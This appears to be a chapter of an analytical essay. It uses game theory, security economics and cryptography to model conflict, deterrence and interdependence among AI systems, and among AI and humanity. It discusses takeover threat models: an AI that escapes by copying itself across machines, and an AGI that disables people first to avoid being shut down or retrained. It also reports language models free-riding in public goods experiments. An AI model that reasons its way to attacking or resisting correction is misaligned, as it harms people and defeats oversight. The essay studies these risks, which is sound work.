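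Nobody would know these durations exactly. If they are normally distributed, with standard deviations of about three days for the lag and the attack time and about one day for the defence time, A's chance of success is about 1/8 with the shorter lag and 7/8 with the longer one. Using these chances as s in the original ledger gives −32.5 and +42.5, so lengthening the lag by ten days changes A's choice from not attacking to attacking.

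Slowing both systems down can save B. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 days, and the lag is 51 days, so A wins by a day. If scarcer resources make attack and defence each take 50% longer, A needs 150 days, but B is ready after 126 (75 days for the defence plus the 51-day lag).

A wins if either the lag or B's defence time is longer than the attack time, however short the other is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both cases fairly likely. In one illustration, someone who expects a lag of months and an attack time of days should put the chance of A prevailing at 0.92 or more. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have no measurements of these durations, and they say that nobody can assign precise values.

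The simplest version of the model rests on eight assumptions:

| Assumption | What could change without it |
|---|---|
| Only A may attack, and only B may defend | B could attack, but A might strike it first |
| Both act as soon as they can | Each acts only if it expects to gain |
| Each knows which of them is ahead | Doubt makes attacking less attractive |
| There are only two systems | Sole control requires beating every rival |
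| An attack succeeds exactly when the target has no completed defence | Success could depend on relative strength |
| There is one round | Later rounds could change the result |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | A must allow for B's response to its attack |
| Bargaining cannot prevent the conflict | Trade could give A a reason to keep a deal |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. Once systems calculate whether to attack, the penalty for failure matters. If a failed attack left A no worse off than not attacking, A would attack however small its chance of success. A system that doubts whether it is ahead has reason to defend itself instead of attacking, because its attack is less likely to work and another system may already be preparing one.

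Adding rivals has a similar effect. If A has a 0.6 chance of beating each of five systems and the results are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. This helps only against an attacker that needs to beat them all. If A is only trying to take B's half of the processor pool, four other well-defended systems don't protect B unless they help defend it. Adding projects could also shorten the lag between one system and the next, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more projects would make dangerous systems harder for people to detect and disable.

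The assumption about bargaining matters most for the question of cooperation, because it rules out the deals that Fearon's states look for. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with Fearon's own explanations for why such deals fail, mainly that A could accept B's concessions and attack anyway. This is a good argument if nothing makes A keep its agreements, but, as they concede, it is weaker where A has much to gain from continued trade with B. The truces among Anthropic's three coding agents were also the kind of deal the model excludes, although none of those agents had a lead over the others.

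Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving systems less information about their rivals' capabilities, because an attacker that is unsure of success is less likely to attack. But when agents can bargain, uncertainty about each other's strength is one of the main causes of fighting. The two authors acknowledge this conflict and attribute it to their assumption that the systems cannot bargain. A designer would therefore need to know whether the systems can make and keep deals before deciding how much to tell them about their rivals.

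### When one system's safety depends on another's

An intruder that gets into one machine on a network can often reach the others through it, so each system's safety depends partly on the others' precautions. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this problem in *Interdependent Security*, using airlines as an example. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still load a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

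Suppose an outsider threatens both A and B, and a break-in costs its victim 100. An unprotected system has a 0.2 chance of a direct break-in. If the other system is unprotected, there is also a 0.25 chance that the intruder arrives through it, and a system's own protection does nothing against this route. Protection costs 18 and prevents all direct break-ins. A second break-in does no further damage. The expected costs, A's first and then B's, are:

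| | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 18, 18 | 43, 20 |
| **A does not** | 20, 43 | 40, 40 |

If B protects itself, A will spend 18 on protection because this removes an expected loss of 20. If B doesn't, the same spending reduces A's expected loss by only 15, because a quarter of the time the intruder would have reached A through B anyway, so A does better to stay unprotected. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore equilibria, although the second costs each of them 40 instead of 18. The game is a stag hunt, like the repeated encounters between A and B. With these numbers, A should protect itself only if it thinks B is at least 60 per cent likely to do the same.

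The problem is worse in large networks. If A has k unprotected neighbours that could each pass on an intruder, protection is worth 20 × 0.75ᵏ to A. This value is about 6.3 with four such neighbours and 1.5 with nine, and it approaches zero as the number grows. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that on a large enough network of unprotected machines, no one has a reason to be the first to pay for protection. The airlines are better off, because a bomb can explode only once and may go to any of the other airlines. With the same probabilities, screening would be worth at least 15 to an airline however many others failed to screen.

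A small push can sometimes move the whole group, an effect that economists call tipping. Suppose five systems share a network and protection costs them 7, 8, 11, 14 and 18. Its value to each depends on how many of the others are still unprotected:

| Other systems unprotected | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of protection | 6.3 | 8.4 | 11.25 | 15 | 20 |

At first no system protects itself, since even the cheapest protection costs 7 and is worth 6.3. If someone pays the first system a subsidy of 1, it protects itself. The second then faces only three unprotected neighbours, so protection costing 8 is worth 8.4 to it. The third, fourth and fifth follow for the same reason, so a subsidy of 1 secures all five systems. Heal and Kunreuther worked out when such cascades occur among agents that differ. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they add that the smallest group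 able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to win over.

In the game between A and B, a subsidy of just over 3 is enough to make A protect itself whatever B does, and B then protects itself without a subsidy. A fine of the same size on unprotected systems would also work, and nobody would pay it if everyone complied. The operator of A and B's processor pool has the power to levy such a fine, but an open network may have no body that can. Making careless systems liable for the damage they pass on would give A a reason to spend up to 45 on protection, but only if investigators could trace the intruder's route. Such tracing can take months, as it did when forensic experts worked out where the bag in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing had come from.

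Kunreuther and Heal also suggest measures that need no government. Airlines that screen bags could refuse transfers from those that don't, or an industry association could make screening a condition of membership. AI systems could similarly refuse connections from unprotected systems, if they had some way to check which systems were protected.

In other cases, one system's defence makes its neighbours less safe. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may go to the next. Hidden protection has the opposite effect, because a thief who can't tell which cars have a tracking device has to worry about all of them. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study of one such device, LoJack, whose buyers received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society. Their airline model assumes a fixed chance of attack, but an intelligent attacker would choose its target, so visible defences on some systems may only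 divert the attacker to the others.

### What advocates propose

Advocates of decentralised defence want to build systems in which a break-in at one point does not spread. Several of them write for the Foresight Institute, which funds research on emerging technologies. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that presents some of the institute's funding priorities, argues for a world of many powerful systems instead of one that controls everything, and lists technical steps towards such a world.

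The main example is seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. A component on seL4 can use a piece of memory or another resource only if it holds explicit permission. Designers can then follow the principle of least authority, giving each component only the access its task requires. An intruder that takes over one component gains no more access than that component had. The developers of seL4 also proved this isolation mathematically. The kernel helped autonomous vehicles and similar systems withstand attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department.

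In the game above, isolation lowers the 0.25 chance that an intruder passes from one system to the other. If that chance falls to 0.05, protection is worth 20 × 0.95 = 19 to A even when B has none, so A buys it whatever B does. Any chance below 0.1 has the same effect. Isolation removes the need for the two owners to trust each other, while a subsidy or a promise only works around that need. Isolation does not stop a component from misusing its legitimate access.

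The post also proposes paying AI systems to find and report flaws, and spreading computation and data among many owners. Encryption that lets a machine compute on data it can't read would allow several firms to train a shared model without handing over their data or the model itself. The post says these methods are not yet practical at large scale, and suggests starting in fields such as medicine, where privacy law may leave no alternative. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for a similar priority since 2023 under the name "defensive acceleration". He wants developers to advance technologies that protect people faster than those that help attackers.

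Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter, uses the United States constitution as a model for spreading defence across many AI systems. The framers gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government in exchange for protection against tyranny. If many AI systems with different goals check each other in this way, people may not have to get any one system's goals exactly right.

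Drexler applies the idea to great powers. He thinks advanced AI could design and build defences on a huge scale, and provide ways to verify that they are only defences, which would meet both of Jervis's conditions for safety. In *Coercive Cooperation* he gives each of two states a payoff of 95 if both choose defensive security. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. He expects informed states that trust each other to choose security. But on his numbers a state would still gain 5 by dominating a peaceful rival, so trust is not enough and the defences have to work, though not perfectly. If a failed bid for domination leaves the state with −100, the bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 97.5 per cent. Drexler admits that his payoffs leave out any pleasure a state might take in crushing an adversary.

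### Shared weaknesses

A's chance of beating five rivals was only 8 per cent because each could hold out independently. If all five run the same model on the same software, one flaw may expose them all, and A's chance returns to 60 per cent. If they are equally likely to share all their weaknesses or none, the chance is about 34 per cent. Five separately owned defences can therefore be little safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety because it forces an attacker to prepare a different attack for each kind of system.

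Copies of one model are alike in much more than the names they give to code branches. In a writing workshop run by Anthropic, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When the researchers asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

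Another of these experiments resembles the shared processor pool. The agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Defences against outside intruders would not have helped, because the overload came from ordinary users that had all adopted the same tactic.

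If attackers and defenders use the same AI model to look for flaws, however, the defender is more likely to find the ones the attacker will find, which favours defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Ideally, defenders would have systems that differ from one another and would search them in ways that find whatever an attacker would. The small overlap between Anthropic's two searches suggests that using the same model as an attacker is not enough to find the same flaws, so defenders may need to search in several ways.

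Variety also has drawbacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that the more AI systems differ, the harder it becomes to align them all with human interests by one method. Verified software creates a similar tension, because proving a kernel secure takes so much work that many systems would probably share the same one. Any weakness outside the proof would then be common to all of them. Sharing a verified kernel may still be safer than using a dozen unverified ones, but that safety would come from the proof rather than from having many different systems.

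### A lead too large to defend against

The most serious objection to decentralised defence is that B can prepare only for attacks it can foresee. The Foresight chapter quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes how an AI that had broken through computer security might copy itself onto millions of machines, improve its own intelligence and develop new weapons. If A did this without B noticing, B's earlier precautions might be irrelevant.

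The lag-attack-defence model can be extended to unfamiliar weapons. B's defence took 10 days because B knew what it was defending against. If B doesn't know, it can start its defence only once it notices A's preparations. If A needs 30 days to prepare and B's defence still takes 10, B has to notice by day 20. If the first sign of the weapon is its use, B loses even with no lag.

How quickly a lead grows also matters. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI project that takes nine months to get from human-level ability to the point where the system drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. In the simple lag-attack-defence model this makes no difference, because a completed defence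 holds against an attacker of any strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether success should depend on relative strength instead. For new kinds of weapon it probably should, and then a defence that was adequate in one month may be useless a few months later.

Current AI systems already differ a good deal in their ability to find flaws. In Anthropic's search, a group of agents running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview found 266. A defender that relied on Opus 4.8 would have missed at least 225 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. This is a rough comparison of two models from one company, and it covers only known kinds of attack.

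Advocates reply partly by doubting that such a lead will arise. The Foresight Institute chapter quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought it much more likely that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad one than that a single AI would be a billion times more powerful than everything else. But A would need a far smaller lead than that. The chapter also argues that a system which is small compared with all the others has an interest in upholding the rules that let it use their work, but this gives a system that has outgrown the others no reason for restraint.

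Drexler replies that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". He gives the example of monitoring gene synthesis everywhere, which could stop someone from making a pandemic organism even if no one could stop a pandemic once it started. This would meet the requirement to notice preparations in time, but the monitoring must be in place beforehand and designed to look for roughly the right things. Drexler acknowledges that so much surveillance could itself lead to a dystopia.

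Fear that one side will gain a decisive lead can also start a fight before either side has one, as in Fearon's problem of shifting power. The Foresight Institute chapter warns that this can happen even if a takeover is impossible, as long as a rival believes it is possible. A strong defence gives B a reason to wait only if B expects that defence to hold after A has pulled ahead.

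## Detection and punishment without a central enforcer

A system that cannot stop an attack may still deter it by catching and punishing the attacker. In the attack ledger this effect is dF, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. B only has to catch A often enough that attacking isn't worthwhile. But if there is no authority over the two systems, some other system has to take on the burden of punishing.

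### The covert adversary

Cryptographers design protocols, fixed sequences of messages, that let parties who distrust each other compute something together. A and B could use one to plan their jobs without showing each other their customers' data. Designers usually assumed either that a dishonest party would follow the protocol but try to learn the others' private data from the messages, or that it might break the protocol in any way. Protecting against the second kind of party takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added an intermediate case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but only if the others are unlikely to catch it. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many companies and politicians, because being caught would embarrass them too much.

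Their protocols have a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties catch a party that tries to cheat, though the cheating may still succeed. In the formal definition, the required detection rate depends on how often a party cheats, because nobody can catch a party in half of all runs if it cheats in only one run in a hundred.

In one protocol, A has to send B a scrambled version of the program they will run together, and could send a false one. So A sends two scrambled copies, B picks one at random for A to open, and they run the other. If A tampers with one copy, B picks that copy half the time, so ε, the chance of catching A, is 1/2. With ten copies, of which B inspects nine, ε is 9/10. In its most efficient form, the two-copy protocol takes only about twice the work of one designed for parties that follow the rules.

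How large ε must be depends on what A stands to gain and lose. Suppose A gains 10 if it cheats undetected, and loses 40 and gains nothing if B catches it. With a chance of detection d, cheating is worth

10(1 − d) − 40d = 10 − 50d,

which is negative once d is above 1/5. In general, the threshold is G/(G + F). If A keeps the 10 even when B catches it, say because it has already read B's data, cheating is worth 10 − 40d and the threshold rises to 1/4. Aumann and Lindell define security for both situations, and only their strongest definition ensures that a detected cheat learns nothing.

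*From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) describes a protocol for groups with an honest majority that catches cheating with probability 1/4, again using roughly twice the resources of the basic protocol. This would deter A if detection cancels the gain from cheating, but A would exactly break even if it keeps the gain.

### The attacker's dilemma

A defender can catch an intruder by noticing any one step of an attack. Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist, called this the "intruder's dilemma" in 2009, and others call it the attacker's dilemma. It partly reverses what security specialists often say, that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If an attack takes five steps and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the defender catches the intruder 23 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of 1/5.

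Large attacks also offer more chances of detection. Suppose A gains 5 for every machine it takes over, but any of the machines may raise an alarm, and A then loses everything it took and pays a penalty of 40. A's expected gain is:

| Machines attacked | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an alarm at each | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −11.8 | −32.6 |
| 5% chance of an alarm at each | 2.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 14.0 | −0.2 |

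If the chance of an alarm is 10 per cent, A loses money by attacking more than three machines. At 5 per cent, A still gains a little by attacking thirty, but gains most by attacking about a dozen. A faces the attacker's dilemma in both cases, but halving the chance of an alarm makes the largest worthwhile attack ten times as big.

A has less reason to avoid repeated attacks than large ones. If the attacks are separate and A keeps what it has already taken, the expected gain from each attack doesn't depend on the others. As long as A stays below the threshold each time, it can expect to gain from every further theft, even though someone will probably catch it eventually.

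The argument also requires B to know whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender that wants to retaliate only against its attacker but has imperfect evidence of who that was. Suppose any of three systems could have attacked B, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. If all three are equally aggressive, each is the culprit with probability 1/3. If one of them, C, starts attacking twice as often as each of the others, the probability rises to 1/2 for C and falls to 1/4 for A. B is now less likely to retaliate against A, so A has less reason to hold back. Baliga and colleagues find that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too.

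Deterrence also requires that someone able to punish survives the first strike, so it cannot work against a system with a lead so large that it can disable all the others at once. The penalty must also matter to the attacker. Exclusion from the processor pool means little to an agent that its owner will delete after a single job. The owner may care a good deal about being excluded, but this restrains the agent only if the owner has made it care about such losses or checks what it does.

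### Who pays for punishment

Suppose A shares the pool with five other systems, and any one of them could stop A's attacks by cutting A off. The system that did so would lose 5 in dealings, while each of the five, including the punisher, would save 2. The five would save 10 between them, but the punisher would end up 3 worse off. Each system therefore does better if another does the punishing, a problem economists call second-order free-riding.

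A coordinated boycott divides the loss among its participants. If all five cut A off together and each loses only 1, each gains more than it loses. But if four are enough to deter A, the fifth gains even more by continuing to trade with A.

One way to get members of a group to punish offenders is to punish those who don't. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a community of traders in which any two may meet only once. Each trader must deal honestly with a partner that followed the rules in its last trade and cheat one that broke them. A trader that fails to cheat an offender has itself broken the rules, so its next partner cheats it. An offender that accepts its punishment returns to good standing after one round.

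In the processor pool, A gains one point by attacking a peaceful partner. In the next round, it must divide the pool peacefully while its new partner attacks, so it gets 0 instead of 2. The rule therefore deters A if 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. This is the same threshold as for the grim trigger between two fixed partners, even though A may never meet its victim again.

Punishing is easy in this game because traders profit from cheating an offender. A boycott is harder to sustain because each trader has to give up a profitable deal. The rule also requires every trader to know how its partner behaved in the partner's last trade. Milgrom and colleagues show that if traders never meet twice and know nothing of each other's past, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat.

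### Judges without police

"The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade" proposes a judge who keeps records but cannot enforce a ruling. The model is based on the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, and on the fairs of Champagne, where a merchant could cheat a customer and leave before anyone found out.

Before a trade, each party can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. After the trade, a victim can complain, but only if it consulted the judge beforehand. The judge awards damages against a cheat, and the cheat decides whether to pay. If it refuses, the judge records this, and nobody deals honestly with it again. Such a system can sustain honest trade if

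(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max(α − 1, f(C)).

Here an honest trade earns 1, cheating an honest partner earns α, a consultation costs Q and a complaint costs C. J is the award to the victim, and f(J) is the cheat's cost of paying it, which may be more than the victim receives. The left-hand inequality means that future trade must be worth more to the cheat than the payment. The right-hand inequality means that the payment must cancel the extra gain from cheating and be large enough to make complaining worthwhile for the victim.

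In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, a consultation costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth 2/3 × 9 = 6 to the cheater, so it will pay at most 6 to keep trading. That payment cancels the extra 6 it gained by cheating, and the 3 that reaches the victim just covers the cost of complaining. The system works even at these high costs, but would fail if any of them were higher.

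The system avoids second-order free-riding by giving traders a private reason to help punish cheats. Traders must consult the judge to be able to complain, and in doing so they learn whom to refuse. The judge might extort money by threatening to damage an honest trader's reputation. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, because the judge also benefits from a reputation for honesty.

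Historians dispute whether anything like this existed. According to Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the wider claim that private institutions successfully replaced public ones in past economies. Kadens concludes in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval merchants had little need for a specialised law of their own. This dispute doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes the Champagne fairs poor evidence that a community of AI systems could do without a public enforcer.

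### Agreeing on what counts as wrong

Milgrom and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what cheating is. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) drops this assumption. In its model, a seller deals with two buyers, each with private views about what counts as bad service, and only a boycott by both can deter the seller. An institution that has no power to punish anyone publishes rules that classify conduct as wrongful or not.

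Suppose the seller charges each of its two buyers 12 per period for a service that is worth 20 to the buyer and costs 7 to provide properly. The seller earns 5 per period from each buyer, and can save 7 by skimping on one of them. If it values next period's earnings at 0.8 of this period's, losing one buyer for that period costs it 4 and losing both costs it 8. The threat of losing only the cheated buyer is therefore too small to deter the seller, but the threat of losing both is enough.

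The other buyer joins the boycott because, if it stayed out, the seller and the first buyer would conclude that it no longer thought the rules worth upholding. The boycotts would then end, and the seller would skimp whenever it could. If an undeterred seller skimps on each buyer one time in five, a buyer that boycotts for one period gives up an average gain of 4. Full deterrence would save it 4 in every later period, worth 16 in total. Joining is therefore worthwhile if at least a quarter of the acts that this buyer considers wrong are also wrong under the public rules, provided it is sure that the other buyer will join too. If it is less sure, the rules must cover a larger share of those acts.

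Hadfield and Weingast conclude that public, stable and general rules can sustain such boycotts if anyone can bring a new kind of complaint. However, their model has only two buyers, and a boycott works only if both take part. In a boycott by a thousand systems, one absence would hardly be noticeable, so each system would have less reason to take part.

AI agents probably meet some of these conditions better than medieval merchants did. They may trade many times a day, and they can check a register instantly and pay damages electronically with little loss. But they may not value future trade, since many agents exist only for one task, and a bad record may not stay attached to an agent that can change its name. Agents may also disagree about what counts as wrong. In Anthropic's experiment with three coding agents, each mistook the others' conflicting orders for deliberate sabotage. A published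 rule about who may change shared code might have prevented much of the conflict, even with nobody to enforce it.

### Costly sanctions among language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models will pay to punish, using a public goods game, in which agents contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone in their group. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally within the group, so an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed. If all seven contributed everything, each ended the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if none contributed.

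Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The prompts did not mention a goal. The experimenters ran the games between January and March 2025 with four conventional models and with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering. The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. A free-rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

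| Players | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
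| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The reasoning models all contributed less than the conventional ones, and the two o1 models free-rode about half the time or more. o1-mini wrote in its reasoning that it would earn most by contributing nothing in a group without sanctions. But o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, compared with five for each of the other models.

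The experiment is weak evidence that punishment makes language models cooperate. GPT-4o hardly punished and still contributed steadily. The model that punished most relative to its rewards, o3-mini at high effort, earned about 37 tokens a round, less than it would have earned if no agent had contributed or punished. The experimenters also shuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could build up a record. This ruled out both a boycott of known offenders and a judge's register.

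*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning reduced both cooperation and the punishment of norm-breakers, and that o1 led groups that included GPT-4o to contribute less. Tewolde and colleagues saw newer models defect, which is consistent with these results, but those models were instructed to maximise their own points.

Experiments from 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether punishment helps. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, let agents in groups of four pay one point to remove three from another agent. Final contributions fell in four of the nine models he could compare, in one case by more than half of the endowment. They fell most in the models that spent most on punishment and didn't change in the two that never punished. In a case from *Bias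 Cascade* (2026), however, an initial round of punishment raised contributions, which stayed higher without further punishment. There may also be less decline for punishment to prevent among language models than among people, whose contributions usually fall as the game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at every model size.

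Neither Bin Tareaf nor Teo tested a leading model of 2026. The only reasoning-trained model Bin Tareaf tested completed too few public goods games to be included in the comparison. The claim that reasoning models free-ride therefore still depends mainly on tests of models released in late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might behave quite differently.

### When the accused is innocent

False accusations weaken deterrence because honesty no longer protects an agent from punishment. In the example with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, if monitoring also falsely flags an honest A with probability e, A loses 40e on average by being honest. Cheating is then worse for A than honesty only when d is above 0.2 + 0.8e. If e is 0.1, B has to catch more than 28 per cent of cheats instead of 20.

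Successful deterrence makes accusations less reliable. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 dealings are attacks, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of attacks but also flags 2 per cent of honest dealings. It will flag about 9 attacks and 20 honest dealings, so roughly two-thirds of the accused are innocent. If deterrence reduces attacks to one in 1,000, about 96 per cent of the accused are innocent, and a system that punishes after a single alarm will mostly punish peaceful systems.

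Harsh penalties can deter theft without good monitoring, which takes many resources, but they also make false accusations more harmful. A penalty of 990 would deter a theft of 10 with a chance of detection of just over 1 per cent. But if monitoring also falsely flags 1 per cent of honest dealings, an honest system loses an average of 9.9 per dealing. If it gains less than that from each dealing, it has a reason to leave, or to disable the systems that might punish it.

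Permanent penalties have the same weakness. If A and B both play the grim trigger and a log wrongly records an attack in one round out of a hundred, there is an even chance that a permanent fight will start within 69 rounds. Milgrom and colleagues' one-round punishment does less damage, but only if A knows it has been accused. Otherwise A will mistake B's punishment for an unprovoked attack and retaliate, and B will treat the retaliation as a second offence.

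Aumann and Lindell require that their protocols practically never accuse an honest party, since a real cheater could otherwise blame a technical fault. But under their basic definition, a machine that crashes halfway through may still look like a cheater. They suggest that each party save its messages to disk so it can restart where it stopped.

B may also be certain that A cheated but unable to prove it to anyone else, which makes a boycott hard to organise. Notes on covert security from the University of Maryland describe protocols that solve this by giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating, which others can check and nobody can forge against an innocent party. These certificates cover only cheating within the protocol. If A floods the pool with requests from machines that nobody can trace to it, B gets no certificate.

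## Mutual dependence as a cost of conflict

If A floods the pool from machines that nobody can trace back to it, A escapes every penalty but still loses whatever B was doing for it. This loss is L in the attack ledger. In the worked example, L is 20 and A still gains 15 from the attack after subtracting L, so L would have to exceed 35 to deter A. The loss can deter A only if B is doing something A values.

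### What A loses by disabling B

The most familiar tie is trade in specialised services. Suppose B's demand forecasts save A's freight company 4 a week by showing when it is cheap to charge the lorries. If A disables B, it loses this saving until it finds or builds another forecaster. If that takes five weeks, L is 20 and A attacks, but if it takes nine, L is 36 and A leaves B alone. B's safety therefore depends on how hard B is to replace as well as how useful it is. Even a service that A uses every minute gives B almost no protection if A could replace it by tomorrow.

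Shared infrastructure restrains A even if the two systems have never traded, because an attack that crashes the pool they both rely on also stops A's work. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, report a similar argument by the political scientist Joseph Nye that states with entangled networks are less likely to launch cyberattacks that could damage themselves. This shared dependence protects B only from attacks that would disrupt the pool. It doesn't deter A from corrupting B's jobs if A can do so while leaving the processors running.

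Two systems can also create a joint stake on purpose. A and B might each pay 20 into an account that releases money only when both sign. If A disables B, B can't sign and A's 20 is stuck, which raises L to 40 and makes the attack unprofitable. An ordinary deposit, which the pool's operator confiscates from proven attackers, deters less because A loses it only if caught. With a 0.3 chance of detection, A would need an extra deposit of about 67 to match the deterrent effect of 20 in the joint account. But A could also lose access to the money in the joint account without attacking, if B refused to sign during a quarrel or broke down.

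In each case, A's dependence on B restrains only A. If B doesn't need A, nothing here stops B from attacking.

### Three games with increasing dependence

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between humanity and a single AGI as a two-player game. The company that owns an AGI with slightly wrong goals wants to switch it off or retrain it. The AGI expects this and wants to disable people first. In the resulting prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone, 5,000 if it attacks a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 if both attack.

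Economic ties change these payoffs. With moderate dependence, the AI system might run supply chains and balance electricity grids while people still operate the power stations and data centres. With deep dependence, the system also needs human labour to repair and extend its hardware, and much of the human economy relies on the system. Illustrative payoffs for the three cases are:

| | No dependence | Moderate | Deep |
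|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, to each side | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| AI system attacks a peaceful humanity | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Humanity attacks a peaceful AI system | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Both attack, to each side | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

A side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets 0 in all three games.

Moderate dependence removes humanity's temptation to attack a peaceful AI system, since peace is now worth 3,500 to humanity and attacking only 3,000. The AI system still gains 500 by attacking a peaceful humanity, down from 2,000. It also does better to attack if humanity attacks, so it attacks in either case. Humanity can work this out, so it attacks too. Each side ends up with 500, half of what it would have got with no dependence, so the ties have made the war more destructive without preventing it.

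With deep dependence, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner, so peace is an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium as well, because a side that expects an attack gets 500 by fighting and 0 by holding back. If humanity thinks the system will attack with probability q, it does best to stay peaceful when

4,000(1 − q) ≥ 500q + 2,000(1 − q),

which means that q must be no more than 0.8. If the system thinks that humanity will attack with probability p, its condition is

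4,000(1 − p) ≥ 500p + 3,000(1 − p),

so p must be no more than 2/3. Both sides can be quite suspicious and still keep the peace. The system needs more reassurance because it has less to lose by attacking. Humanity also has to consider what the system believes, since a system that expects an attack will strike first even though it would prefer peace.

Moderate dependence may thus leave the decision to fight unchanged. Under deep dependence, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, but each may still attack if it doesn't trust the other to stay peaceful. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the thresholds are sensitive to them. If mutual attack in the third game left the AI system with 1,500 instead of 500, staying peaceful would be its better choice only if the chance of being attacked were below 40 per cent.

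The same reasoning applies to A and B if their payoffs have the same pattern, but there are reasons to expect a different one. Neither system owns the other, so A needn't fear that B will retrain it, and A may start out less tempted to attack. But people and AI systems currently need each other partly because they have different abilities. For example, software needs people to replace a failed cooling pump. A and B are both software running on the same processors, so each could more easily learn to do the other's work and so need it less.

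### Many small trades against one attack

Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They don't expect a contract against war to work, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case. They put their hope in ordinary contracts that are small enough for courts to enforce, such as an hour of computing time in exchange for a vaccine design.

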